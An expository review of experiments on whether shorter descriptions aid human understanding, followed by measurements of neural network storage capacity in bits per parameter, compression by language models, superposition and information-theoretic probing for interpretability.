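Theorems about storage space concern what a machine can look up, so only experiments can show whether people find shorter descriptions easier to understand. Yampolskiy, Suzuki and Wang, and Rao all assume in some form that a comprehensible explanation must be short. The experiments only partly support this assumption. Length matters, but often less than unfamiliar concepts or the number of steps a reader has to carry out.

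### Learning a rule from examples

*Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) tested whether rules with shorter formulas are easier for people to learn. Participants learned to recognise invented species of amoeba that differed in three or four yes-or-no features, such as whether the nucleus was large and whether it was shaded. For each species, they saw all the members and non-members on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds. Then they had to say whether each amoeba belonged to the species, one at a time.

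Feldman measured a rule's length by counting how many times features appear in the shortest formula that expresses it using only "and", "or" and "not". "Large and shaded, or large and unshaded" shortens to "large", so its length is 1. "Large and shaded, or small and unshaded" can't be shortened, so its length is 4.

The starting point was a 1961 study in which Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins compared six types of rule. Each type picks out four of the eight possible combinations of three features, here called a, b and c.

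| Type | Rule | Difficulty in 1961 | Length according to Feldman | Shortest possible length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | a is absent | easiest | 1 | 1 |
| II | a and b are both present or both absent | second | 4 | 4 |
| III | without c, a must be absent; with c, b must be absent | third, about equal with IV and V | 6 | 4 |
| IV | at most one feature is present | about equal with III and V | 6 | 5 |
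| V | a is present exactly when b and c both are | about equal with III and IV | 6 | 6 |
| VI | an even number of features is present | hardest | 10 | 10 |

Feldman's lengths match the order of difficulty perfectly only because two of them are wrong. Finding the shortest formula is computationally very hard, so Feldman used approximate methods, which missed shorter formulas for types III and IV. For type III, "neither a nor c, or c without b" picks out the same four combinations with four mentions instead of six. With the correct lengths, types II and III tie, although people found II easier, and types III, IV and V differ, although people found them about equally hard. Only the easiest and hardest types keep their places in the ranking.

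The match also depends on the language used to write the formulas. If formulas could also use "exactly one of the two", type VI would need only three mentions, the same as type V, but people find type VI harder. The invariance theorem doesn't help with such small rules.

Feldman's own experiments covered 41 types of rule in six families, with 20 to 57 people per family. Accuracy fell as length rose. People also did better when the species was the smaller group of amoebas than when it was the larger one. This would explain the old puzzle of why people learn "a and b" more easily than "a or b". Both have a length of 2, but "and" picks out only one of the four possible combinations, while "or" picks out three.

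Length and the size of the group together explained about half of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.50). Within single families, length explained between 37 and 98 percent. The highest figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because two of the families contain only three types each, and three points easily fall near a straight line. Feldman acknowledged that much of the variation remained unexplained, especially for rules with four features.

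Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the result important but asked how far it would extend beyond this restricted kind of concept. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, extended it to regular and irregular categories in two dimensions, and found that minimum description length gave a good account of how well people learned them. Goodman, Tenenbaum, Feldman and colleagues (2008) described the work of 1961 and 2000 as the high point of a research programme that judged a concept's difficulty by the syntax of its definition.

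Feldman's participants saw examples, not formulas, and had to find the rule or memorise the members. The result therefore shows that rules with short formulas are easier to learn from examples, but not that short formulas are easier to read than long ones.

### Reading a rule that a machine has found

Muggleton and colleagues tested whether people could use rules that they had failed to find themselves. They gave 22 students examples from an invented branch of chemistry and asked them to work out when a reaction was "exothermic". Thirteen students wrote down rules, and only one got them right. The other 21 students in the study answered an average of 1.76 out of seven test questions correctly. They then read four rules that a learning program had derived from the same examples, and their average rose to 5.24. Judging by the test statistic, the average gain was about 1.7 times the standard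 deviation of the individual gains.

Another 21 students saw the rules without first trying to find them and scored 4.33, which was not significantly different. The students could use the short description once they had it, but almost none could find it.

An earlier experiment by the same team tested the effect of length more directly. They showed 78 students programs that defined family relations under meaningless names such as "p". "Great-grandparent" takes eight rules if the program can refer only to mothers and fathers, because each of the three steps can go through either. If the program first defines "parent", three rules are enough. The shorter program had only a marginal effect on scores (p = 0.09). This effect appeared only among students who saw meaningless names throughout and did not have to suggest a meaningful name until after the test questions.

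Recognising the concept seemed to matter more. Students who realised that "p" meant, say, "grandparent" answered significantly more questions correctly, although the abler students may have been better at both tasks. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students, some wrote meaningful names next to the program, unprompted, before answering the questions.

### Longer rule sets and new concepts

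*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured how much different kinds of complexity hinder a reader. Its rule sets recommended food or medicine for imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. A rule might state what an alien wants to eat if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. Participants had to choose a suitable recommendation, check whether a given one was suitable, or decide whether a change in circumstances would alter its suitability.

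Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people online for each of six experiments and kept only those who passed a set of practice questions, which left 52 to 70 people per experiment. The table gives the extra time people took for correct answers.

| Change to the rule set | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each line's conclusion | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
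| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Defining the new concepts separately instead of writing them out where needed | 13.0 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 seconds (not significant) | 0.9 seconds (not significant) |

After correction for the number of tests, the effects of length are significant only in the medicine version. (The paper's text names the food version instead, but its p-values show that this is an error.) The effects of new concepts are significant in both versions.

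A new concept therefore slowed readers down as much as five or six extra lines. Defining something once and then referring to it by name can shorten a program, but here separate definitions made reading slower. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that readers may have lost time because they had to look at both the definition and the rule that used it, which were in different places.

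None of the changes had a significant effect on accuracy. People who could use a two-line rule set could also use a ten-line one, but took about eight or nine seconds longer. However, Lage and colleagues had told them to put accuracy before speed, and expect that with a time limit people would have made mistakes instead of taking longer. The type of question mattered at least as much as length. In the experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about changed circumstances than to choose a recommendation, and they made more mistakes.

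A rule set's length can also be a poor guide to how much work it takes to get an answer. A flowchart with a thousand questions may need only ten for any particular case. Slack, Friedler and colleagues therefore counted the operations needed to run a model on a given input (*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, 2019). In their study of 1,000 people, accuracy fell as this number rose, both when participants worked out the model's answer and when they predicted how a small change to the input would affect that answer.

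### Visible workings and the model's mistakes

Even a complete and very short description can make a model harder to predict. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. One version used two features, adding \$350,000 per bathroom and \$1,000 per square foot to a constant. The other used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Both gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments. In the first two experiments, each participant saw one version, with its workings either visible or hidden, and another group had no model.

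After practicing on ten apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for new ones. Those who could see the two-feature formula did best, by about 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second (calculated from the published test statistics). Those who could see the eight-feature formula did worst.

The eight-feature formula consists of nine numbers, and anyone with a calculator could use it to reproduce every one of the model's predictions. But people who saw the formula guessed the predictions less accurately than people who had seen only the model's answers for the practice apartments. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but found the same pattern in both experiments.

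The experiments also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, for which the formula predicts far too high a price. People who could see the formula's workings stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't, even though the workings showed that each bathroom added \$350,000. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and a little over 0.3 in the second.

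In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and seeing its workings made no difference. In the fourth, which used only the two-feature formula, the effect returned at about 0.35 standard deviations. But it essentially disappeared among participants who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This suggests that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself.

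Showing participants how the model worked also didn't make them more willing to rely on it when it was right. On ordinary apartments, participants with a model made better estimates than those without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions.

The researchers used the visible formula to find the flaw. They could see how heavily it weighted bathrooms, so they designed an apartment for which its prediction would be wrong. The formula was easy to inspect for someone looking for errors, but showing it to everyone by default made errors harder to notice.

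### The cognitive window

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) also reports that an explanation can make people worse at a task. The researchers disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands and resources, because most adults already play the original well. They used a learning program to produce rules for winning, then turned the rules into text and pictures.

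In the rules, a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third cell is empty. To win in two moves, a player should make a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. The opponent can then block only one of the player's pairs. The strategy for winning in three moves builds on this rule and is much longer.

The main comparison involved 58 online recruits with average initial scores. All practised on nine positions and saw the right answers, but only half also saw explanations.

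| Position | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| Win in one move | no difference |
| Win in two moves | better than practice alone (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | performance fell after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect. A further trial with the island game compared seven students with two, which was too few to draw a conclusion.

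Ai and colleagues explain the results with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation helps only if it meets two conditions, one for learning the rules and one for applying them. The first limits the number of possible rule sets a learner would have to search through. If a strategy consists of n rules, each built from one of m templates with at most j conditions, and there are p basic concepts, this number is

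mⁿ · p^((1 + j)n).

The island game has four templates, two basic concepts and at most two conditions per rule. Each extra rule therefore multiplies the number of possible strategies by 4 × 2³ = 32, which adds 5 bits to the length of the strategy. Ai and colleagues estimated from what participants wrote about their moves that the online recruits could handle two rules (10 bits) and the students four (20 bits). The strategy for winning in three moves has seven rules when written out in full, or 35 bits.

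This limit on human capacity is remarkably low, and it is measured as description length in a language suited to the game. However, the estimate comes from the same small experiment as the harmful effect it is meant to explain, so it needs a test with new participants and other games.

The second condition is that applying the rules must take less effort than solving the problem with minimal background knowledge. Ai and colleagues measure effort by adding up the symbols in every expression a computer evaluates as it runs the rules. Making a single move comes to 34 symbols. They call this measure a variant of Kolmogorov complexity, but it measures work, so it has more in common with logical depth. The rule for winning in one move fails this condition because players who follow it still have to look for a winning move.

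The concept of a pair helps because a player can quickly count pairs instead of looking ahead. A player who knows only what counts as a legal move and a win has to go through the opponent's possible replies. New concepts slowed people down in Lage's experiments, but those participants had to learn new definitions for each question, and the definitions didn't save them similar work.

A follow-up, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), concludes from the same framework that people struggle to understand complex models and models that cannot provide abstract descriptions. Ai and colleagues are more cautious about the limits of explanation, noting that how to show something cannot be explained is still an open question.

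### Chunks and what the reader already knows

The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, but that an item can be a group of symbols, called a chunk. Lage and colleagues give the example of "CIAFBINSA", which is easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. A reader who has never heard of these agencies has to remember nine letters.

Some designers of AI systems have treated such limits as rules for explanations. According to Ai and colleagues, an early program that learned chess endgames defined each concept with at most seven clauses, give or take two. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) relies on a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which people were most accurate when an explanation contained at most eight concepts. The largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16.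 The 2026 paper reports that most of its own explanations have eight concepts or fewer, but this count does not test whether people understand them.

Conditional complexity, K(x|y), seems a natural way to account for the reader's knowledge. Here x is a text and y is everything the reader knows. A medical report then has a lower complexity for a doctor than for a patient, because the doctor already knows the terms. This improves on K(x), which is the same for every reader.

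How much people can remember depends on the number of items, not the number of bits. Nine random letters take about 42 bits. If the nine letters instead form three abbreviations from a thousand that the person knows, they take about 30 bits. This cuts the bits by less than a third, but it cuts the number of items to remember by two thirds, from nine to three.

K(x|y) also doesn't measure the time readers need to use what they know. The complete table of perfect chess play has a very low conditional complexity for anyone who knows the rules, but they still can't work it out during a game.

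Readers also have to notice which part of their knowledge applies. The invented chemistry of Muggleton and colleagues was the grandparent relation with different names. Every student knew what a grandparent was, and a short list of substitutions would have turned that knowledge into the rule, so K(x|y) was small for all of them. Yet only one of the 22 found the rule. The island game relies on the same difficulty, since players who recognised it as noughts and crosses could have used what they knew about that game.

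Readers' existing vocabulary may not be an especially compact code either. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared everyday human categories, such as birds and furniture, with how more than 40 language models represent the same words. The human data came from 1970s psychology studies and covered 1,049 items in 34 categories.

They scored each set of categories by adding two quantities, where a lower total is better. The first is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is. With 34 categories of equal size, this would be about 5 of the 10 bits needed to identify one of the 1,049 items. The second is distortion, which is how widely the items in a category are scattered in the model's internal representation.

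When Shani and colleagues grouped the words by their positions in a model, the groups matched the human categories fairly well, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models were much worse at reflecting which members of a category people consider typical. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. For most models, the correlation with human ratings of typicality was below 0.2.

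The models' groups always had a better total score than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient concepts that preserve more meaning and allow flexible reasoning. But the human categories had little chance of scoring better, because the comparison measures distortion by distances inside the model, and the method that formed the models' groups looks for groups that make those distances small.

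The study also recruited no new participants and didn't test whether the human categories help people reason or understand. The weak match on typicality is better evidence that people and models organise concepts differently. Shani and colleagues found no correlation between a model's compression score and its results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

### Small tasks and a narrow test of understanding

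All these experiments used tiny bodies of knowledge. Feldman's rules had at most four features, Lage's rule sets had at most ten lines apart from definitions, and the longest strategy in the island game had seven rules. Even a small language model is far outside this range. Participants also had only minutes, or at most about an hour, with unfamiliar material, whereas doctors and engineers spend years learning their subjects.

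The delay per line can't simply be scaled up to much longer rule sets, because someone with a sorted list doesn't have to read every line. None of these studies tested how well people can use a long description that has an index or a search function.

Longer explanations can also be better. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Kulesza and others in which people needed fairly complete explanations to form an accurate picture of how a recommendation system worked. They also cite two studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret.

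Most researchers test understanding by asking people to predict a model's output. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) suggests that prediction tests have a less clear theoretical basis than tests of whether people have an accurate mental picture of the model, and that prediction tests usually don't show participants the whole model at once. Different tests can also give different results. In the apartment experiments, the people who were best at predicting the two-feature model were no better at deciding when to follow it, and they were worse at correcting its mistakes.

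Comprehensibility also includes knowing the reasons for an answer, which few of these experiments tested. Ai and colleagues asked participants to explain some of their moves, mainly ones they had got wrong or hesitated over. For positions that took three moves to win, none of the 86 explanations met the standard for a good description of the strategy, even though 48 to 74 percent of the moves they were asked to explain were correct, depending on the group.

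## Measurements on neural networks: how much they store and how far it compresses

A language model with 8 billion weights stores far more than the ten-line rule sets that slowed people down in experiments. A weight that takes up 16 bits on disk may hold less than 16 bits of knowledge, so the model's file size doesn't show how much it stores. To measure this, researchers train networks on invented data whose information content is known exactly. They report the result in bits per parameter, where a parameter is any number that training adjusts, usually a weight.

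### Invented people and random strings

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models from scratch on English sentences describing up to 20 million invented people. A program chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and gender at random from fixed lists. The lists allow about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ combinations, so recording one person's details takes 47.6 bits, plus a few for the name.

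To measure what a model had learned, they looked only at the words that carry facts. Suppose there are 200 possible birth cities. A model that is guessing gives the right one a probability of 1/200, so specifying the city takes 7.6 bits. If the trained model gives it a probability of 1/2, specifying it takes only 1 more bit, so the weights supply the other 6.6. Adding up the bits supplied by the weights over all facts and people gives a minimum for the information they contain, since random facts can't be worked out from anything else.

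Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and none exceeded 2.3. After 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce the amount stored, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

These were ideal conditions. When seven eighths of the training text was useless and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge. Marking the useful passages with a special tag raised this to half.

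Allen-Zhu and Li also compared models trained on biographies written in many different wordings with models trained on biographies that each had one fixed wording. Both kinds of model stored close to 2 bits per parameter. Those trained on varied wordings could learn to answer questions such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?", but the researchers' earlier work had found that a model trained on fixed wordings can recite the text and still answer almost no such questions. Two networks can therefore hold nearly the same amount of information but differ greatly in how easily facts can be retrieved from them.

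*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) also treats access separately from storage, in networks that run the same layers several times. Earlier work had found that this repetition doesn't raise the 2-bit capacity. The paper uses probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity, to measure after how many repetitions a stored fact becomes readable.

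Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings instead of facts. These strings have no regularities to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. Each string has 64 symbols from an alphabet of 2,048, or 704 bits. If a trained model gives a string the probability p, someone who has the model can encode that string in log₂(1/p) bits. If that takes 100 bits, the model has stored the other 604.

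Morris and colleagues added strings to the training data until the amount of information the network stored stopped rising. A network with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits. Networks of different shapes stored an average of 3.5 bits per parameter when each parameter took up 16 bits, and 3.8 when it took up 32. Doubling a network's file size therefore increased its capacity by only 9 percent.

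They also looked at ordinary text, where a model can save bits by memorizing a sentence or by learning English. To measure only memorization, they counted the bits a model saved beyond what a reference model trained on far more text could save. Small models memorized until they were full, and only then began to predict new text better. They mention one theory that a network with no room left for individual examples has to store what the examples have in common.

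### Later estimates

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the test with random strings and got 3.95 bits per parameter for a whole network. They got 2.0 to 3.4 for LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of an unchanged model. These figures are sensitive to the set-up. Stopping after a sixteenth of the training time lowered them by 14 to 34 percent. An adapter on an untrained network stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, but 3.23 once the researchers added one trainable number that scaled the network's outputs.

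*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and found a capacity of only 0.78 bits per parameter. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that larger networks memorize random sequences after fewer presentations, and that the largest can do so after one.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest network that could learn a set of random facts without mistakes, showing it each fact up to 40,000 times. They found that the number of facts a network can learn grows exponentially with its width, the number of values it uses to represent each word. They suggest that language models may be able to hold substantially more than earlier estimates.

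But the exponential growth appears only when the embedding table is left out of the parameter count. The table has a row of parameters for every person or thing the facts mention, so it gets longer as facts are added. In the largest test, a network learned 49,920 facts of about 14 bits each, about 700,000 bits in total, with only 4,617 parameters outside the table. Even at 32 bits each, those parameters could hold at most 148,000 bits, so most of the knowledge must be in the table, which has about 316,000 parameters. Counting the parameters both inside and outside the table gives 2.2 bits per parameter, close to the figure from 2024.

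| Work | What the network learned | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | facts about invented people, 1,000 exposures | about 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | the same, 100 exposures | about 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | random strings | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | random strings, whole network | 3.95 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | random labels | 0.78 |
| Basareh and colleagues | random facts, larger data sets | 2.04 to 2.19 |

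All these networks were small and learned artificial data. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested real language models with 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, such as the year a little-known museum was founded. If about 500 years are plausible, the answer takes 9 bits, and a model cannot work them out by reasoning. Among 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose in proportion to the logarithm of the model's size (R² = 0.91).

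Newer models of a given size were no better at these questions than older ones, although small models have been catching up with much larger ones on reasoning tests for years. Li concludes that better training fits more skill into a given number of parameters, but not more obscure facts. This is a problem for the strong claim, because the knowledge that most clearly resists compression is the kind anyone can look up in a reference book.

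### Twenty years of reading

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters holds 16 billion bits. English text carries roughly 1 bit per character, because so much of it is predictable. At six characters per word, including the space, 16 billion bits correspond to about 2.7 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 20 years to read that much text.

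Suzuki and Wang's figure of fourteen years, for a slightly smaller model, is similar. They counted more bits per weight and more bits per character, and the two differences largely cancel out.

The estimate also assumes that the text is as dense as ordinary prose. The sample biography that Allen-Zhu and Li print uses 54 words to convey 47.6 bits, apart from the name. At that density, 16 billion bits would fill about 336 million biographies, which would take about 138 years to read.

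These figures support the weak claim, but they aren't evidence that a single fact is hard to look up. If the 336 million biographies were in alphabetical order, finding one would take at most 29 comparisons.

### Language models as compressors

A language model can compress a text because it predicts each symbol from the ones before it. The usual method, arithmetic coding, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. In an example from *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023), the letter A has a probability of 0.45 and gets the interval from 0 to 0.45. After A, the model gives I a probability of 0.6, so "AI" gets 60 percent of that interval, from 0.09 to 0.36.

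After the last symbol, the sender transmits a binary fraction that lies inside the remaining interval. The interval's width equals the probability p that the model assigns to the whole text, so the fraction needs about log₂(1/p) bits, and better predictions produce a shorter file. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text.

Delétang and colleagues compressed the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, compressed the text far more than ordinary compression software did, but it lost this advantage when they counted its weights as part of the compressed size.

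| Compressor | Compressed size | With the model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Network with 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

A minimum description length (MDL) total includes the weights because the receiver can't decode anything without them. If they weren't counted, a program that contained Wikipedia could "compress" it to a single bit. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, and its compression rate is 14.7 percentage points better than LZMA2's, so it would have to compress about 950 gigabytes of similar text before its total was smaller than LZMA2's. Ordinary compression doesn't shrink the weights much, and saved only about a tenth on a network with 38 million parameters.

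Another method, prequential coding, avoids sending the weights. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and training program. The sender encodes a first batch of data using the network's poor predictions, both sides train their copies on that batch, and the sender uses the improved network to encode the next one. At the end, the receiver has the data and an identical trained network.

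The early batches take more bits to encode than they would with the finished network. Finzi and colleagues add up this excess in their quicker estimate of epiplexity. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats the total as the network's own description length, so a simple network is one that training can produce from few examples. The size of the weights file is therefore only an upper limit on the information needed to specify a network. Prequential coding doesn't make the network easier to interpret, however, because the receiver ends up with the same weights.

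### Why some networks tolerate rounding

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau et al., 2025) used singular learning theory to explain why some networks compress further than others. The theory describes how a network's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, changes with its weights. We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which every weight is a horizontal direction. If training ends at the bottom of a bowl, changing any weight makes the predictions worse.

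Neural networks more often end up in something like a valley, where some changes to the weights have no effect. For example, if only the product of two weights matters, 2 and 3 work exactly as well as 1 and 6. Researchers call this degeneracy, and it saves bits because the sender doesn't have to specify a position along the valley floor precisely.

The learning coefficient, λ, measures degeneracy. As ε shrinks, the volume of the region where the loss is within ε of its minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ. If the loss is bowl-shaped around its minimum, λ is d/2, where d is the number of weights, and degeneracy makes it smaller. For a bowl with two weights, λ is 1, but if one of the weights has no effect on the loss, λ is 1/2.

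Urdshals and colleagues prove that there is a two-part code for n examples whose length exceeds the ideal by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows, where m is a whole number that also depends on the shape of the valley. The ideal is the length for someone who already knows the true probabilities. For a network with 1,000 weights and a million examples, the leading term is about 10,000 bits if the minimum is a bowl. If degeneracy lowers λ to 100, it is about 2,000. The theorem assumes that some setting of the weights matches the true probabilities exactly, which is unlikely for a language model.

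They then tested the idea on Pythia, a family of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. At various stages of training, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss had risen by 0.5. A rise that large cuts the typical probability of the right next token by about 40 percent, but other thresholds gave similar results. Over a large part of training, models with a higher estimated λ needed finer rounding, and the relationship was nearly linear (R² = 0.98).

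The fit leaves out some stages of training. Nobody knows the true λ of such large models, and the estimates depend on settings the researchers choose. Still, the two measurements come from separate procedures, so their close agreement is good evidence that degeneracy predicts how far a network can be compressed.

### Compression and performance on new data

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* examines whether networks with shorter descriptions also do better on new data. It measures description length by prequential regret, which is how many more bits prequential coding needs to encode the training labels than the finished network does.

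The experiments used 540 networks trained to classify the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection. Regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between a network's loss on training images and its loss on new ones, compared with 0.25 for an older estimate of the information in the weights. Another 99 networks, trained on a collection with a hundred classes, showed a similar pattern, except for three that had barely learned anything.

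The paper also uses regret to derive an upper limit on the number of mistakes on new images. This limit depends on a condition that can't be checked directly, and as printed it rules nothing out, since even a network that gets every new image wrong stays within it. The proof includes the bits needed to specify which images were used for training, so it can exclude only outcomes less probable than any single way of dividing the images into training and test sets. The evidence is therefore the correlation, which comes from image classifiers and hasn't been tested on language models.

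Neither this result nor the one on rounding measures readability. Rounding a weight from 0.1374 to 0.14 shortens the file but doesn't make it any clearer what the weight does, and a network can classify new photographs well even if no one understands how.

### Superposition

Efficient storage can also make a network harder to inspect. Researchers inspect a network by looking for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. In superposition, each feature is a pattern of activity across several neurons, which are units whose activity is a single number. The patterns overlap, which lets the network store more features than it has neurons but makes inspection harder than if each feature had its own neuron.

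Suppose two neurons have to represent five features. We can treat their activities as the coordinates of a point and give each feature its own direction, with the five directions spaced 72 degrees apart. To read a feature, we measure how far the point lies in its direction. If only feature 1 is present, we get a reading of 1 for it, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. By ignoring readings below 0.5, we correctly identify feature 1 as the only one present.

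If features 1 and 3 are both present, each reads only 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, reads 0.62. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial features and found that the networks stored them in overlapping directions when the features were rare.

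Larger networks have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions. Basareh and colleagues cite a classical result that the number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For example, 4,096 neurons can fit a million directions with no two overlapping by more than 0.12, on a scale where 1 means identical.

A single neuron's activity then reveals little. In the example with five features, a reading of 0.31 on the first neuron could mean feature 2 or feature 5. The directions are difficult to find, but someone who knows them can still read any feature with a short calculation, as with a compressed index that only a machine can search.

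It is less clear how common superposition is. The largest network in the experiments by Basareh and colleagues represented each of 16,640 people and things with 19 numbers, so their patterns had to overlap. But that network was tiny, learned random facts and dealt with only one at a time. For large language models the evidence is indirect, because nobody has a complete list of their features to compare with the number of neurons. Many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers have found more meaningful directions than neurons. Both observations fit superposition, but they don't show how much of a model's knowledge is stored this way, or how much larger the model would have to be to store it without overlap.

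## Description length as a guide for taking networks apart

Anyone who wants to understand a network first has to divide it into parts, and there are far too many ways of doing so to test each one on people. Most methods therefore use a measure that a computer can calculate, often description length, as a stand-in for readability. Of two equally accurate accounts of the network, the computer selects the one that takes fewer bits. This can work well, but usually only if researchers add a second condition that excludes short accounts nobody could use.

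### Information that is present but hard to extract

A simple way to inspect a network is to train a probe that predicts some property of the input from the network's internal activity. For example, a probe might use the activity at the word "love" to predict whether the word is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. A powerful probe might learn the grammar from its own training, so its success doesn't necessarily show that the network represents parts of speech.

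Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the number of bits that the activity R reveals about the property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T|R).

H(T) is the entropy of the property, and H(T|R) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows the activity. On this view, a more accurate probe is always better, because a poor one underestimates the information.

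This leads to an awkward theorem about BERT, a language model that turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the whole sentence. According to the data-processing inequality, a calculation on some data can't add information about anything else. BERT calculates its numbers from the sentence S, so they can't reveal more about the grammar than S does. But two different sentences practically never produce the same numbers, so in principle someone could also calculate S from the numbers, and S can't reveal more than they do. Therefore

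I(T; BERT(S)) = I(T; S).

A perfect probe would find exactly as much grammar in BERT as in the plain text. It would find the same amount in an untrained network with random weights, as long as different sentences still produced different numbers. The surveyor's encrypted table is similar, since encryption with a fixed key is reversible and so destroys no information about the heights.

Real probes can miss information that is present. In eleven languages, Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of context. BERT's numbers determine the word, so they must contain at least as much information about its part of speech as fastText's do. But in six of the languages, the probes extracted less from BERT. In Turkish, the part of speech has an entropy of 3.03 bits, of which 0.36 bits remained unexplained after probing BERT and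 0.23 after probing fastText. The probes couldn't learn to extract the rest of BERT's information from the available training data. The paper recommends studying ease of extraction but does not try to define it.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a way to measure it. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a network's activity for 950,000 words, and Alice wants to tell Bob each word's part of speech. A good probe shortens her message, but Bob needs the probe too, so the measure is the total length of the probe and the message. Alice can send the probe's weights, each only as precisely as necessary, or use prequential coding, in which she and Bob train identical probes as the data arrive.

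They tested this on ELMo, an older language model, with real parts of speech and with a control task in which each word in the vocabulary had a random tag.

| Layer of ELMo | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kilobits | 267 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kilobits | 470 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 kilobits | 612 kilobits |

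Layer 0 represents each word without its context. The probe was more accurate there on random tags than on real ones, because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real tag may depend on the sentence. But the probe had to memorise the random tags one by one, which made the code much longer. After the training method removed unnecessary neurons, the probe for real tags had 33 and 49 neurons in its two hidden layers, and the probe for random tags had 214 and 137.

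Accuracy also depended heavily on the probe's design. For layer 0, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly with eight of ten probe designs, while code length ranked them correctly with all ten.

Code length is therefore a good measure of how easily a machine can inspect a network. It indicates how much a program must learn before it can read a property that someone has already named and labelled. Voita and Titov did not test whether people could follow what the probe had learned.

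### Sparse autoencoders and the cost of a long dictionary

Sparse autoencoders can find features that nobody has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's activity as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary of directions. It is trained to reproduce the activity closely with as few active entries as possible. Researchers often use the number of active entries, called L₀, as a proxy for readability.

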